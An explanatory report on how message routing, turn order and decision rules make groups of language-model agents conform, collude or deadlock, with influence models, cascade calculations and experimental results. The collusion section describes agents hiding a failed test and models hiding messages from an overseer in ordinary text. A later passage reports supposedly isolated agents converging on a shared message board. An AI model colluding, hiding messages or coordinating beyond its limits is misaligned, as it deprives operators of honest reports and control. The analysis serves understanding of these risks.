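# How communication structure and turn order cause failures in groups of AI agents

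## Communication structure, turn order and three kinds of group failure

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while working on one task. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions, tools and context (the text the model reads before it produces its next output). Developers build such groups to divide long jobs, to have one agent check another's work, or to collect several opinions on one question. For every group, they must decide which agents receive whose messages and in what order the agents speak or act. Even when the agents and the task stay the same, those decisions can affect whether the group gives in to a wrong answer, whether some members work together against the group's purpose, and whether the group finishes at all.

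Suppose five agents must decide whether a software change is safe to release. Each reads the same change and, working alone, reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. If they answer separately, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides, the group is right whenever at least three agents are. The probability of that is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or 83.7%.

Measured gains are smaller. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of published comparisons between agent groups and single models, reanalyzed results from Choi and colleagues (2025) on 14 pairings of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a majority vote over five answers 74.7%. A two-round debate among five agents fell between them, at 71.5%. If the five votes were independent yes-or-no verdicts, each right 67% of the time, the majority would be right about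 80% of the time. Copies of one model tend to miss the same problems, which would explain much of the shortfall, and benchmarks of uneven difficulty probably explain some of it.

### How one agent's output enters another's context

One agent's output reaches another only if the surrounding software copies it. Suppose one release reviewer writes that the change breaks the login test. The software adds that sentence, usually with the speaker's name, to the context of every agent that should receive it. On each of those agents' next turns, the model generates its reply from that sentence, the task and the agent's own instructions.

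Products differ in how widely they share messages among agents. In the group chat of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software toolkit for building agent groups, each agent keeps a separate session, but a coordinating component sends every reply to all the other agents before the next one replies. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, "subagents" return a result only to the agent that called them, while members of an "agent team" message each other directly.

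An agent receives another agent's claim as ordinary text, with no mark of how reliable it is. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that prepare the configuration for a software deployment. One passes on the name of a verified software image, another names a different image, and the last writes a valid configuration that leaves out the verified image. The configuration would pass any check that tested only whether the file was complete.

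### The common structures

A group's topology is the pattern of who receives whose messages. Engineers draw it as a graph, with agents as nodes and message routes as lines between them.

In a chain, each agent writes only to the next. One reviewer assesses the change, the next revises that assessment, and so on until the fifth reviewer's version becomes the verdict. A ring is a chain in which the fifth reviewer's message goes back to the first, so the group can go round again. In a hub-and-spoke structure, or star, all messages pass through one central agent. For example, four reviewers might report to a release manager and hear only from the manager. Broadcast sends every message to every agent, as in a group chat. Debate is usually broadcast with a set procedure, in which the five reviewers answer separately, read each other's answers, and revise their own over one or more further rounds.

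### Who hears whom, who goes when, what is visible and who decides

The topology doesn't determine when each agent speaks, what it can see at that moment, or how the group turns several answers into one. People often treat these as a single choice because a product may set all three with one option.

Turn order is the rule for when each agent speaks or acts. Under round-robin, agents speak in a fixed cycle, and each sees what came before. Under a simultaneous rule, agents write their messages in the same step, without seeing what the others are writing. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each agent read a different part of a hospital patient's record, and the agents had to predict where the patient would go after discharge. In all the conditions below, every agent received every other agent's messages.

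| Turn order | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 50.7% | 3.28 | 25,663 |
| One by one, fixed order | 57.8% | 1.30 | 6,470 |
| One by one, random order | 45.2% | 1.65 | 9,531 |

Scores under the fixed and random turn orders differed by more than 12 points, even though each agent had the same audience in both. Turn order also changed how long the groups talked, because they stopped when they agreed. None of the nine group set-ups beat the 60.8% that a single agent reached with the summary of the hospital stay.

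It is easy to misjudge from a diagram what an agent can see. Microsoft describes its group chat as a star because a central component picks the next speaker, but every participant sees the full conversation, so in terms of who influences whom it is a broadcast. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) point out more generally, in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, that a star with few links may still expose a shared state to every agent. Visibility also depends on how much history the software keeps. Wang and colleagues distinguish a full log of the last round, a summary that each agent writes for itself, and a summary that a central agent writes for everyone. Anyone reviewing a group should therefore check the text each agent receives before relying on the diagram.

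The same messages can lead to different decisions under different decision rules. Suppose three reviewers favour releasing a change, one opposes it on general grounds, and one opposes it because a test fails. A majority vote would release the change. A rule that lets any concrete objection block a release would stop it, and a release manager with the final word could decide either way.

### Conformity, collusion and deadlock

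Conformity means that an agent changes its answer because others hold a different one, whether or not they are right. The reviewer who found the broken login test conforms if it reads four approvals and withdraws its objection. Experimenters usually record the answer an agent gives alone, show it the answers of others, and count how often it switches. The human benchmark is Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people judging the length of lines went along with a unanimous wrong group 32% of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), six models with a mean baseline solvability (how reliably a model solves the tasks alone) of at least 70% conformed 10.4% of the time. Across all twelve models, ability did not significantly predict conformity. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, where an operator most wants independent opinions.

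A round of discussion corrects some wrong agents and misleads some right ones, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models the balance. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during the round, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The new share is *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, so the round does harm whenever *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). For the five release reviewers, *p* is 0.7. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, discussion raises each reviewer's accuracy to 72%. If *b* is 0.2 instead, accuracy falls to 65%. The model simplifies by keeping both rates constant however many colleagues are right, but it explains why discussion is more likely to harm a good group than a poor one.

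Collusion occurs when some agents coordinate on an aim that conflicts with the group's assigned one. For example, two reviewers might agree to leave a failed test out of their reports so that the release goes ahead. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe collusion more broadly as secretive cooperation at the expense of others. One of their cases is the German petrol market, where stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Those algorithms were not language models, and they may have colluded without being told to. Language models can also collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. In an experiment the report cites, GPT-4 got such messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

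To measure collusion, an evaluator needs to know what honest behaviour would have produced. Two possible measures are regret, the gap between the group's result and the best result it could have achieved, and coalition advantage, how much the colluding members gain relative to the rest. Regret alone doesn't distinguish collusion from incompetence, because a group of poor reviewers also falls short of the best result.

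Deadlock means that the group cannot proceed because each agent waits for another or holds what another needs. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave its agents equal status and let them claim tasks through a shared file, with a lock so that no two could claim the same task. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and some failed while still holding one. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Most of this was queueing rather than deadlock, since the group still made progress, but a lock held by a failed agent blocks every agent that needs it. Deadlock can also arise in conversation. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports cycles of mutual waiting among agents of equal rank. The usual measures of deadlock are the share of runs that hit the time or round limit without an answer, the share of time agents spend waiting, and output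 per agent as the group grows.

### Where these failures sit among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and what their operators want from them. Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but fail to act together. Conflict happens when agents with different objectives miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that the operators did not want. Deadlock among agents on the same team is a form of miscoordination. So is the failure in a driving experiment from the report, where one model had been trained on the American convention for letting emergency vehicles pass and the other on the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

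Conformity fits less neatly, because an agent that gives in to a wrong majority may fully share the group's objective. It is closer to what the report calls a risk factor, a mechanism that can produce failures largely regardless of the agents' incentives. The report lists seven: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Network effects, in which a small change in the agents or their connections produces a large change in the group's behaviour, bear most directly on communication structure. In the report's demonstration, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and the experimenters tested after each rewrite whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. The chain of rewrites reduced accuracy from about 96% to under 60%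 by the eighth rewrite, although no rewrite was malicious and no agents disagreed.

### When structure counts as a cause

To show that a structure causes a group to fail or succeed, an experimenter must change only the structure and keep the models, prompts and task the same. Psychologists used this design to study small human groups around 1950. *When Order Matters* (2026) applied it to turn order by having the same strong agent and two weak ones debate, with the strong agent speaking either first or last. The strong agent's influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) ran each simulated travel-planning meeting three times and rotated the participants through the speaking positions, so that no position always went to the same participant.

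Comparisons of systems already in use rarely meet that standard. Liu and colleagues found a strong statistical association between topology and type of failure in 851 execution records, but the records came from software frameworks that also differed in many other ways. They therefore added 408 runs in which one code base produced all four of their topologies, and the associations kept the same general pattern. Mazumder and colleagues attribute 7–40% of the variance in whether a piece of information survives its passage through the group to topology. They designed each task together with its topology, arguing that real pipelines are built that way and that a forced mismatch would create errors of its own. Although they also compared tasks of similar domain and complexity, the percentage still describes realistic combinations of task and topology, so it does not measure the effect of changing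 the topology of a given group.

Even a clean swap of topology usually changes two other things: the number of messages and the length of each agent's context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the bill for a debate in which *K* agents run for *T* rounds and read only the previous round's messages. With a prompt of *c* tokens and answers of *ℓ* tokens, the total is *KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ*. The first part pays for the answers themselves, the rest for reading colleagues. The same accounting, applied to the five release reviewers with a prompt of 1,500 tokens and answers of 500, gives these figures:

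| Structure | Model calls | Total tokens | Longest input to one agent | Separate answers for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers and a vote | 5 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 5 |
| Chain | 5 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Hub-and-spoke, hub decides | 5 | 12,000 | 3,500 | 6 |
| Broadcast, one round-robin cycle | 5 | 15,000 | 3,500 | 7.5 |
| Ring, two simultaneous rounds | 10 | 22,500 | 2,000 | 11.25 |
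| Debate, two rounds | 10 | 30,000 | 3,500 | 15 |

A two-round debate costs as much as 15 separate answers. If mistakes were independent, a majority of 15 reviewers would be right 95% of the time, so a debate that was right 90% of the time would beat the five-way vote but be less accurate than 15 separate reviewers at the same cost. Real experiments show gaps of similar size in the number of turns groups take. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), groups with a central agent averaged 27.7 turns, while hybrid groups, which add direct contact between peers, averaged 44.3.

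Extra token use does not always explain why one communication structure outperforms another. Orogat and colleagues fixed the model, prompts, task and stopping rule and asked groups of 4 to 100 agents to agree on one value. Only fully connected groups succeeded consistently, taking three rounds at every size. At 100 agents, a sparser network with mostly local links used about four times as many tokens over 15 rounds and still failed.

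Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this reasoning into a rule that a gain counts in favour of communication only if the group beats a non-communicating baseline that used at least as many resources. If a baseline used no more resources than the group and did at least as well, the gain doesn't count. The 74.7% vote was the opening round of the 71.5% debate, so it used fewer resources as well as scoring higher, and communication brought no benefit on average.

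Matching the resources is hard. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a sequence of agents the same allowance of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent scored 55.1% and the sequence scored 50.7%. With 100 tokens, the sequence scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%, but the sequence also wrote 527 visible words to the single agent's 138, because the model was only asked to stay within the allowance.

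The kind of task matters too. The five release reviewers all read the same change, so their messages can add computation but no new evidence. If each had read a different file, their messages could share facts the others lacked, and voting silently would lose those facts.

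## Working out who hears whom and whose view counts most

The first step in setting up or reviewing a group of agents is to draw a graph of how text actually moves between them, which may differ from the one in the design document. The graph has an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever something A writes can end up in B's context, by any route. Design diagrams usually show the messages but often omit the places where agents leave text that other agents later read.

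### Links that diagrams miss

Agents can pass material to each other through shared storage, most simply a shared folder. *RepLLM* (2025), a system whose agents reproduce published networking research, has a directory that every agent can read and write, so any agent can pass material to any other. With a shared memory, one agent stores a note and the software later retrieves it for another. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence against poisoned memories, follows each stored item as agents write, retrieve and reuse it, because an item can pass between agents that never message each other. A shared cache, which keeps results so that agents don't have to compute or download them again, also links the agents that use it.

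Agents can also be linked through an orchestrator, the component that hands out work and collects results. It may summarise one reviewer's findings in its instructions to the next, which connects the two reviewers, but the orchestrator selects which findings to pass on. If a language model writes the summary, that model belongs in the graph as a separate agent. Tool outputs can connect agents too. When one agent edits the code and another runs the tests, the test results carry information about the edit.

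Agents may use such links even when nobody has told them that other agents exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for named entries. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of them each held half of one calculation. In one run, one agent could work out 39 and the other 34, and the right answer for both was the product, 1,326. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents submitted the right answer in 48 of 50 runs. In a follow-up, both were right in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store, and in none when each agent had a private store with the same interface. In a second, independently built version of the experiment, the number fell from 47 to none.

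Models differed widely in whether they used the link. At least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs with GPT-5.4, in 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They differed mostly because some agents wrote nothing down. In the 501 runs where another agent's entry was visible, some agent read it in 493. The prompt also mattered. GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when the prompt included the ordinary instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without it. Changing the model or prompt can therefore lead agents to use a link they had not used before. It is safer to draw every link that agents could use and then mark the ones they do use.

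Hidden links can matter at a much larger scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated came to share a message board, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active on it in one phase joined the collective project.

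To find out which links agents use, an operator needs a record of who wrote each item and who read it. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating shared stores, giving each agent its own set of entry names, and logging access. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, lists tool outputs, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents among the events to log. It adds that a chronological log is not enough because it does not show which events depended on which. Even a recorded read does not prove that the item influenced the agent that read it. For example, one of the arithmetic agents found another's result, 77, under the entry name it had used for its own result, judged 77 wrong, and submitted its own answer of 52.

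Reconstructing the communication graph from ordinary logs is possible but unreliable where agents share state. In Liu and colleagues' method, a language model proposes relations between agents, citing a log passage as evidence for each, and the group is then assigned to one of their four topologies. The method was correct for 93.8% of their records from existing frameworks, but a framework's style could have revealed the topology. On the runs from a single code base, accuracy fell to 76.5%, and for groups with a shared message pool it was only 56.9%.

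### Estimating influence by repeated averaging

The graph shows who can affect whom. To estimate by how much, researchers often start from a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent's view is a number, such as the probability it gives to a release being safe. In every round, each agent replaces its view with a weighted average of its own view and the views it hears:

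*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is agent *j*'s view after round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1, with no weight on agents it can't hear. If every agent can reach every other by some route, and at least one keeps some weight on its own view, the group converges on a single value. That value is a weighted average of the starting views, and an agent's weight in it measures the agent's influence.

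If all links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to itself and its neighbours, an agent with *d* neighbours gives each view a weight of 1/(*d* + 1). The sum of all agents' views, each multiplied by that agent's *d* + 1, stays the same from round to round, because each old view enters the new sum once through the agent itself and once through each neighbour. So when the group agrees, the weight of an agent's starting view in the common view is its *d* + 1 divided by the sum of *d* + 1 over all agents.

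In a star of five agents, the hub has a weight of 5 (its four neighbours plus itself) and each spoke has a weight of 2, for a total of 13. The hub's starting view therefore makes up 5/13 of the group's final view, about 38%, and each spoke's makes up 2/13, about 15%. If the release manager at the hub starts at 1 (certainly safe) and the four reviewers start at 0, the manager's view moves to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.37 over the first three rounds and settles at 0.38. Each agent's share is 20% both in a ring, where it has a weight of 3 out of 15, and in a complete graph, where everyone hears everyone and each agent has a weight of 5 out of 25.

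Overlooking a link makes these shares wrong. If two of the four reviewers also read each other's notes in a shared folder, each of them counts for 3 and the sum rises to 15. The manager's share falls to 33%, and each of the two reviewers' shares rises to 20%. If all four reviewers share notes, the supposed star is a complete graph and the manager has no more influence than anyone else.

The hub's share also depends on how much agents trust their own views. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the star. If each spoke puts a weight of *a* on its own view and the hub puts *h* on its own, the hub's share is (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *h*). Equal weighting means *a* = 1/2 and *h* = 1/5, which gives 5/13 again. If the spokes put 80% on their own views and the hub stays at 20%, the hub's share drops to 20%. If instead the hub puts 80% on its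 own view and the spokes stay at 50%, its share rises to 71%.

### One-way chains and stubborn agents

In a one-way chain, the first agent hears nobody, so its view never changes. The second agent keeps averaging its view with the first agent's and moves closer to it each round. The third agent does the same with the second agent's view, and so on down the chain. If the rounds continue long enough, the first agent's starting view becomes everyone's, so its influence is 100%.

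Many real chains run only once, which changes whose view counts most. Suppose five reviewers work in sequence, and each one after the first gives equal weight to its own view and the assessment it receives. The last reviewer's view then accounts for half of the final verdict, and the first reviewer's for only a sixteenth. But if each later reviewer gives 90% weight to the assessment it receives, the first reviewer's view accounts for 0.9⁴, or 66%. The influence of the agent that writes the first draft therefore depends on how readily later agents rewrite it.

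An agent that never changes its view has the same effect as the first agent in a repeating chain, wherever it is in the group. Abedini and colleagues show that if a connected group has one such agent and the others keep averaging, they all end up with its view. Real agents may partly keep to their first answers. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, allows for this by adding to DeGroot's average a constant pull towards each agent's starting view.

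When agents are pulled back toward their starting views, position matters again. Suppose one of five agents never changes its view, and each of the others settles on a view that is half its own starting view and half the average of the views it hears. By the formulas in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the stubborn agent then contributes 60% of the group's average final view if it is the hub of a star, 36% in a complete graph and 28% if it is one of the star's spokes.

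### How fast a group agrees

The same weights determine how quickly disagreement fades. Arrange them in a matrix with one row per agent. An eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of views. Complete agreement has an eigenvalue of 1, since averaging equal numbers changes nothing. Patterns of disagreement shrink, and the slowest of them shrinks by the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂ (ignoring its sign). Once that pattern dominates, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds. For five agents with equal weights, the results are:

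| Structure | Share of the final view | Size of λ₂ | Rounds to halve disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 20% each | 0 | Full agreement after one |
| Star | Hub 38%, spokes 15% each | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Two-way ring | 20% each | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| One-way ring | 20% each | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| One-way chain, repeated | First agent 100% | 0.50 | 1.0 in the long run |

Both rings give every agent equal influence, but disagreement shrinks three times as fast in one as in the other. Speed also depends on the number of agents. In a two-way ring of 20 agents, disagreement takes about 21 rounds to halve, whereas a complete graph of 20 still agrees after one round. The eigenvalue describes the long run, so it can mislead about the early rounds. In the repeated chain, the first agent's view doesn't reach the fifth agent until round four. If agents two to five start out agreeing, the fifth agent needs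 seven rounds to move halfway towards the first agent's view.

### Tests with language-model agents

Language models don't calculate averages when they read each other's messages, so the averaging model needs testing. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, by Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues at EPFL and other institutions (ICASSP 2026), tested it with 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin and remote work for 80 rounds. Prompts gave each agent a starting stance and told it to put 60% or 80% of the weight on its own view and split the rest equally among its neighbours. Another model scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for".

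DeGroot's model predicted the speed of agreement well. Across 110 experiments, the time disagreement took to halve closely followed the eigenvalue formula. But the model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against in only 32% of cases, about the same as guessing (33%). Groups tended to move against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side. The result on speed is also limited because the prompts told the agents what weights to use. When Yazici and colleagues left out the self-weights, the remaining spread of views doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale of 0 to 1.

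A likely explanation is that each model has a preferred view on each topic and drifts towards it. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted several averaging models to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull towards one fixed view for each model and topic cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The fitted weight of this pull was 17–37% per time step, compared with at most 4% for the agents' own starting views.

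Even a modest pull soon affects the group's average view more than the graph does. With a pull of 20% at each step, the starting views make up 64% of that average after two steps but only 11% after ten. By then, the hub's 38% share of the starting views amounts to about 4% of the outcome. Influence estimates from the graph should therefore be more useful for short discussions than for long ones.

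Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that agents' updates often don't fit an averaging model at all. An average always lies within the range of its inputs, but eight small open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, left that range in 22–68% of exchanges. Some of this was drift that also occurred without any message from another agent. When the two views were well apart, 5–24% of updates moved away from the other agent's view. In 640 groups of 12 agents, changing the topology with the same model shifted final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

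The title's conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Each agent heard only one neighbour per round, even in the complete graph, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent reads many colleagues at once. In DeGroot's model, connectivity affects how fast the group agrees, so it is unsurprising that connectivity did not explain the group's final position. A shift of 0.11 could also change a release decision if the group is close to the threshold.

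Other experiments support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, at least as a description after the fact. Abedini and colleagues found a close fit in stars and complete graphs. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, found the same for five agents that all heard each other and answered multiple-choice questions over five rounds. But the best-fitting weights changed from question to question. A few agents dominated, whereas equal weighting would have given each agent 20% of the influence. The best predictor of which agents would dominate was their confidence in their first answers, especially relative to the others. Confidence helps a group only if confident agents are usually right, and the graph doesn't show whether they are.

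Some distortion also arises when agents put their views into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how opinions changed as they passed through text. The GPT models exaggerated views in both directions, Llama 4 shifted them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated negative ones. Replacing one agent's model can therefore change the outcome even if all the links and instructions stay the same.

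### Predicting failures from the graph's spectrum

In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) tried to use a matrix's spectrum, the set of its eigenvalues, to predict several failures before running any agents. From the matrix of weights, *P*, they calculated *M* = *I* + 0.9*P* + 0.9²*P*² + …, where *I* stands for each agent's effect on itself. *M* adds up influence along routes of every length, discounting each further step by 10%. They then took three numbers from *M*: the spectral radius, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue; the spectral gap, which is the difference in size between its two largest eigenvalues; and the condition number, which measures how unevenly *M* amplifies small changes.

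In the test, agents running the small model Qwen2.5-7B had to keep updating a record correctly over 12 steps. In the chain, one agent handled each step. In the star, four agents proposed an update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, criticised each other's and voted. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Number calculated from the graph | What it should predict | Calculated values | Measured result |
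|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | Effect of a disturbed input on the final answer | Chain 10, mesh 13, star 29 | Chain 238, mesh 247, star 444 |
| Spectral gap | Speed of agreement | Chain 0, star 9.00, mesh 9.23 | Star fastest, then mesh; disagreement grew in the chain |
| Spectral radius | Accumulated error | Chain 1, star 10, mesh 10 | Chain 2,094, mesh 1,241, star 1,184 |

Only the condition number ranked all three structures correctly, but a random ranking would be right one time in six, and the difference between chain and mesh was far too small to distinguish from chance. More clearly, a disturbed input did the most damage in the star, which had the highest condition number. The spectral gap correctly ranked the chain last but put the mesh ahead of the star, though the mesh's measured speed varied so much between trials that its true rank is uncertain.

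The spectral radius predicted that the chain would accumulate the least error, but the chain accumulated the most. Parks and Alharthi explain this by the small mistakes that agents make at every step, which the spectral radius ignores because it describes only how an existing disturbance grows. A chain passes each mistake on, whereas combining four proposals averages out some of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, averaging four answers should halve the error, so the chain's error should be twice that of the mesh and the star. It was 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. However, the mesh and the star also used at least four model calls per step to the chain's one, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of their structure from that of the extra computation. A correction for averaging restores the right order, but only for the three structures whose results it was meant to explain.

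## Choosing whether agents answer separately or one after another

The averaging models assume that every agent starts with its own view. Under round-robin, only the first reviewer forms its view before reading anyone else's. The second reads one verdict before judging the change, and the fifth reads four. If the software instead holds back every answer until all five are in, the group starts with five views and can still discuss them afterwards.

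### People who heard a wrong answer first

Hearing others answer first can lead people to make mistakes even on easy questions. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested 123 male students, each in a group whose other members were working for the experimenter. The group called out in turn which of three lines matched a fourth, and the student spoke next to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, all the others gave the same wrong answer. The students were wrong on 36.8% of those trials, compared with 0.7% for people who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone. Students varied widely, with 24% never giving in and 27% giving in on at least eight of the 12 trials.

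In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and still found the effect, with an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers reduced the error rate to 25%.

In a popular article on the experiments, Asch (1955) reported that one person giving the wrong answer had little effect, while two produced errors 13.6% of the time and three 31.8%. Larger majorities added little. A single partner who gave the right answer cut errors to a quarter of their former level. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors to 9%.

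*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), by Deutsch and Gerard, distinguishes two main reasons why people follow a group. They may take the others' answers as information about what is true, or they may go along to be accepted. Private answers help tell the two apart, since a person gains no acceptance from an answer the group never learns. When Asch had 14 students write their answers after hearing the group, errors fell to 12.5%, a third of the rate for spoken answers but about 18 times the rate for people who heard nobody. Nearly all of these students expected the experimenter to compare their answers with the majority's, so some social pressure probably remained.

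In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018), 21 participants judged shades of grey after three others had spoken. Each participant answered sometimes aloud and sometimes by typing. Participants showed both compliance, which is conforming only when answering aloud, and acceptance, which is conforming even when typing. Compliance was greater with three others than with two.

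A language model has no reputation among its peers to protect, although training that rewards agreeable replies could still push it to seek their acceptance. A secret ballot, which hides each agent's answer from the others, can remove only this pressure to be accepted. The software has to withhold any early verdict until the agents have answered, so that they don't treat it as information.

### How a sequence locks on to a wrong answer

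Information alone can lead a group to the wrong choice, even if every member reasons well. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens and called it an information cascade. A cascade starts when the earlier choices outweigh anything the next person could know privately, and everyone from then on makes the same choice.

Suppose the five release reviewers speak in turn and announce only a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Before anyone looks at the change, it is equally likely to be either. Each reviewer makes a private assessment that is right 70% of the time, and flips a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. In this example, the change is unsafe.

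The first reviewer has only its own reading, so it wrongly says "safe" with probability 0.3. The second reviewer then also says "safe" if it misreads the change too (0.3), or if it reads the change correctly but the coin flip that breaks the tie between the two readings lands on "safe" (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). The probability that both say "safe" is therefore 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5%.

The third reviewer then correctly reads the change as unsafe. But it has already heard "safe" twice, which happens 59.5% of the time when a change is safe (0.7 × 0.85) and 19.5% of the time when it isn't. The two verdicts give odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of "safe", and its own reading gives odds of 7 to 3 against. Together they leave a 57% probability that the change is safe, so the reviewer says "safe". The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have said this whatever it had read, so it learns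 nothing from the third verdict and faces the same choice. It therefore says "safe" too, as does every later reviewer.

If the first two reviewers disagree, which happens 21% of the time, their verdicts cancel out and the third starts afresh. In the long run, the share of sequences that lock on to the wrong answer is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. The same readings do much better if the reviewers answer separately:

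| | Separate answers | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five is wrong | 16.3% | 24.9% |
| All five agree | 17.0% | 79.0% |
| Unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.4% | 24.7% |
| Majority of a very large group is wrong | Close to 0% | 24.7% |

The third row matters most to anyone who reads the group's output. Five matching verdicts are strong evidence if the reviewers answered separately, but if they answered one after another, the five are little better evidence than the first two alone. Adding reviewers to the sequence doesn't help, because the later ones add no independent judgment.

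The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held the reverse, so a single draw indicated the right urn two times in three. Participants each drew a ball without knowing which urn it came from, kept the result private, and announced in turn which urn they thought it was. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 runs.

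The calculation is idealised. Language models don't apply probability theory so neatly, and copies of one model often misread a change in the same way, which makes separate answers less reliable too. The calculation also assumes that reviewers share their verdicts but not their evidence. If each one passed on its actual reading, the fifth could weigh all five readings and would be wrong only 16.3% of the time, the same as the vote. Agents usually write more than a verdict, but a reviewer that has already read two approvals may write a justification for approving and leave out what it would have noticed alone.

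### Three models under both formats

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared agents answering simultaneously with agents answering in turn (round-robin) on 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas. The dilemmas were the posts that most divided commenters in a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from before mid-2025, debated mainly in pairs. They chose among five verdicts, such as "the writer is at fault" or "nobody is", and had up to four rounds to agree. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures how the format affects agreement and cannot show which format is more accurate.

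When both models answered at the same time and then read each other's replies, the results were:

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed later | Never agreed | Dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | About half | Over a third | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
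| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The published shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so the table shows only roughly when that pair agreed.

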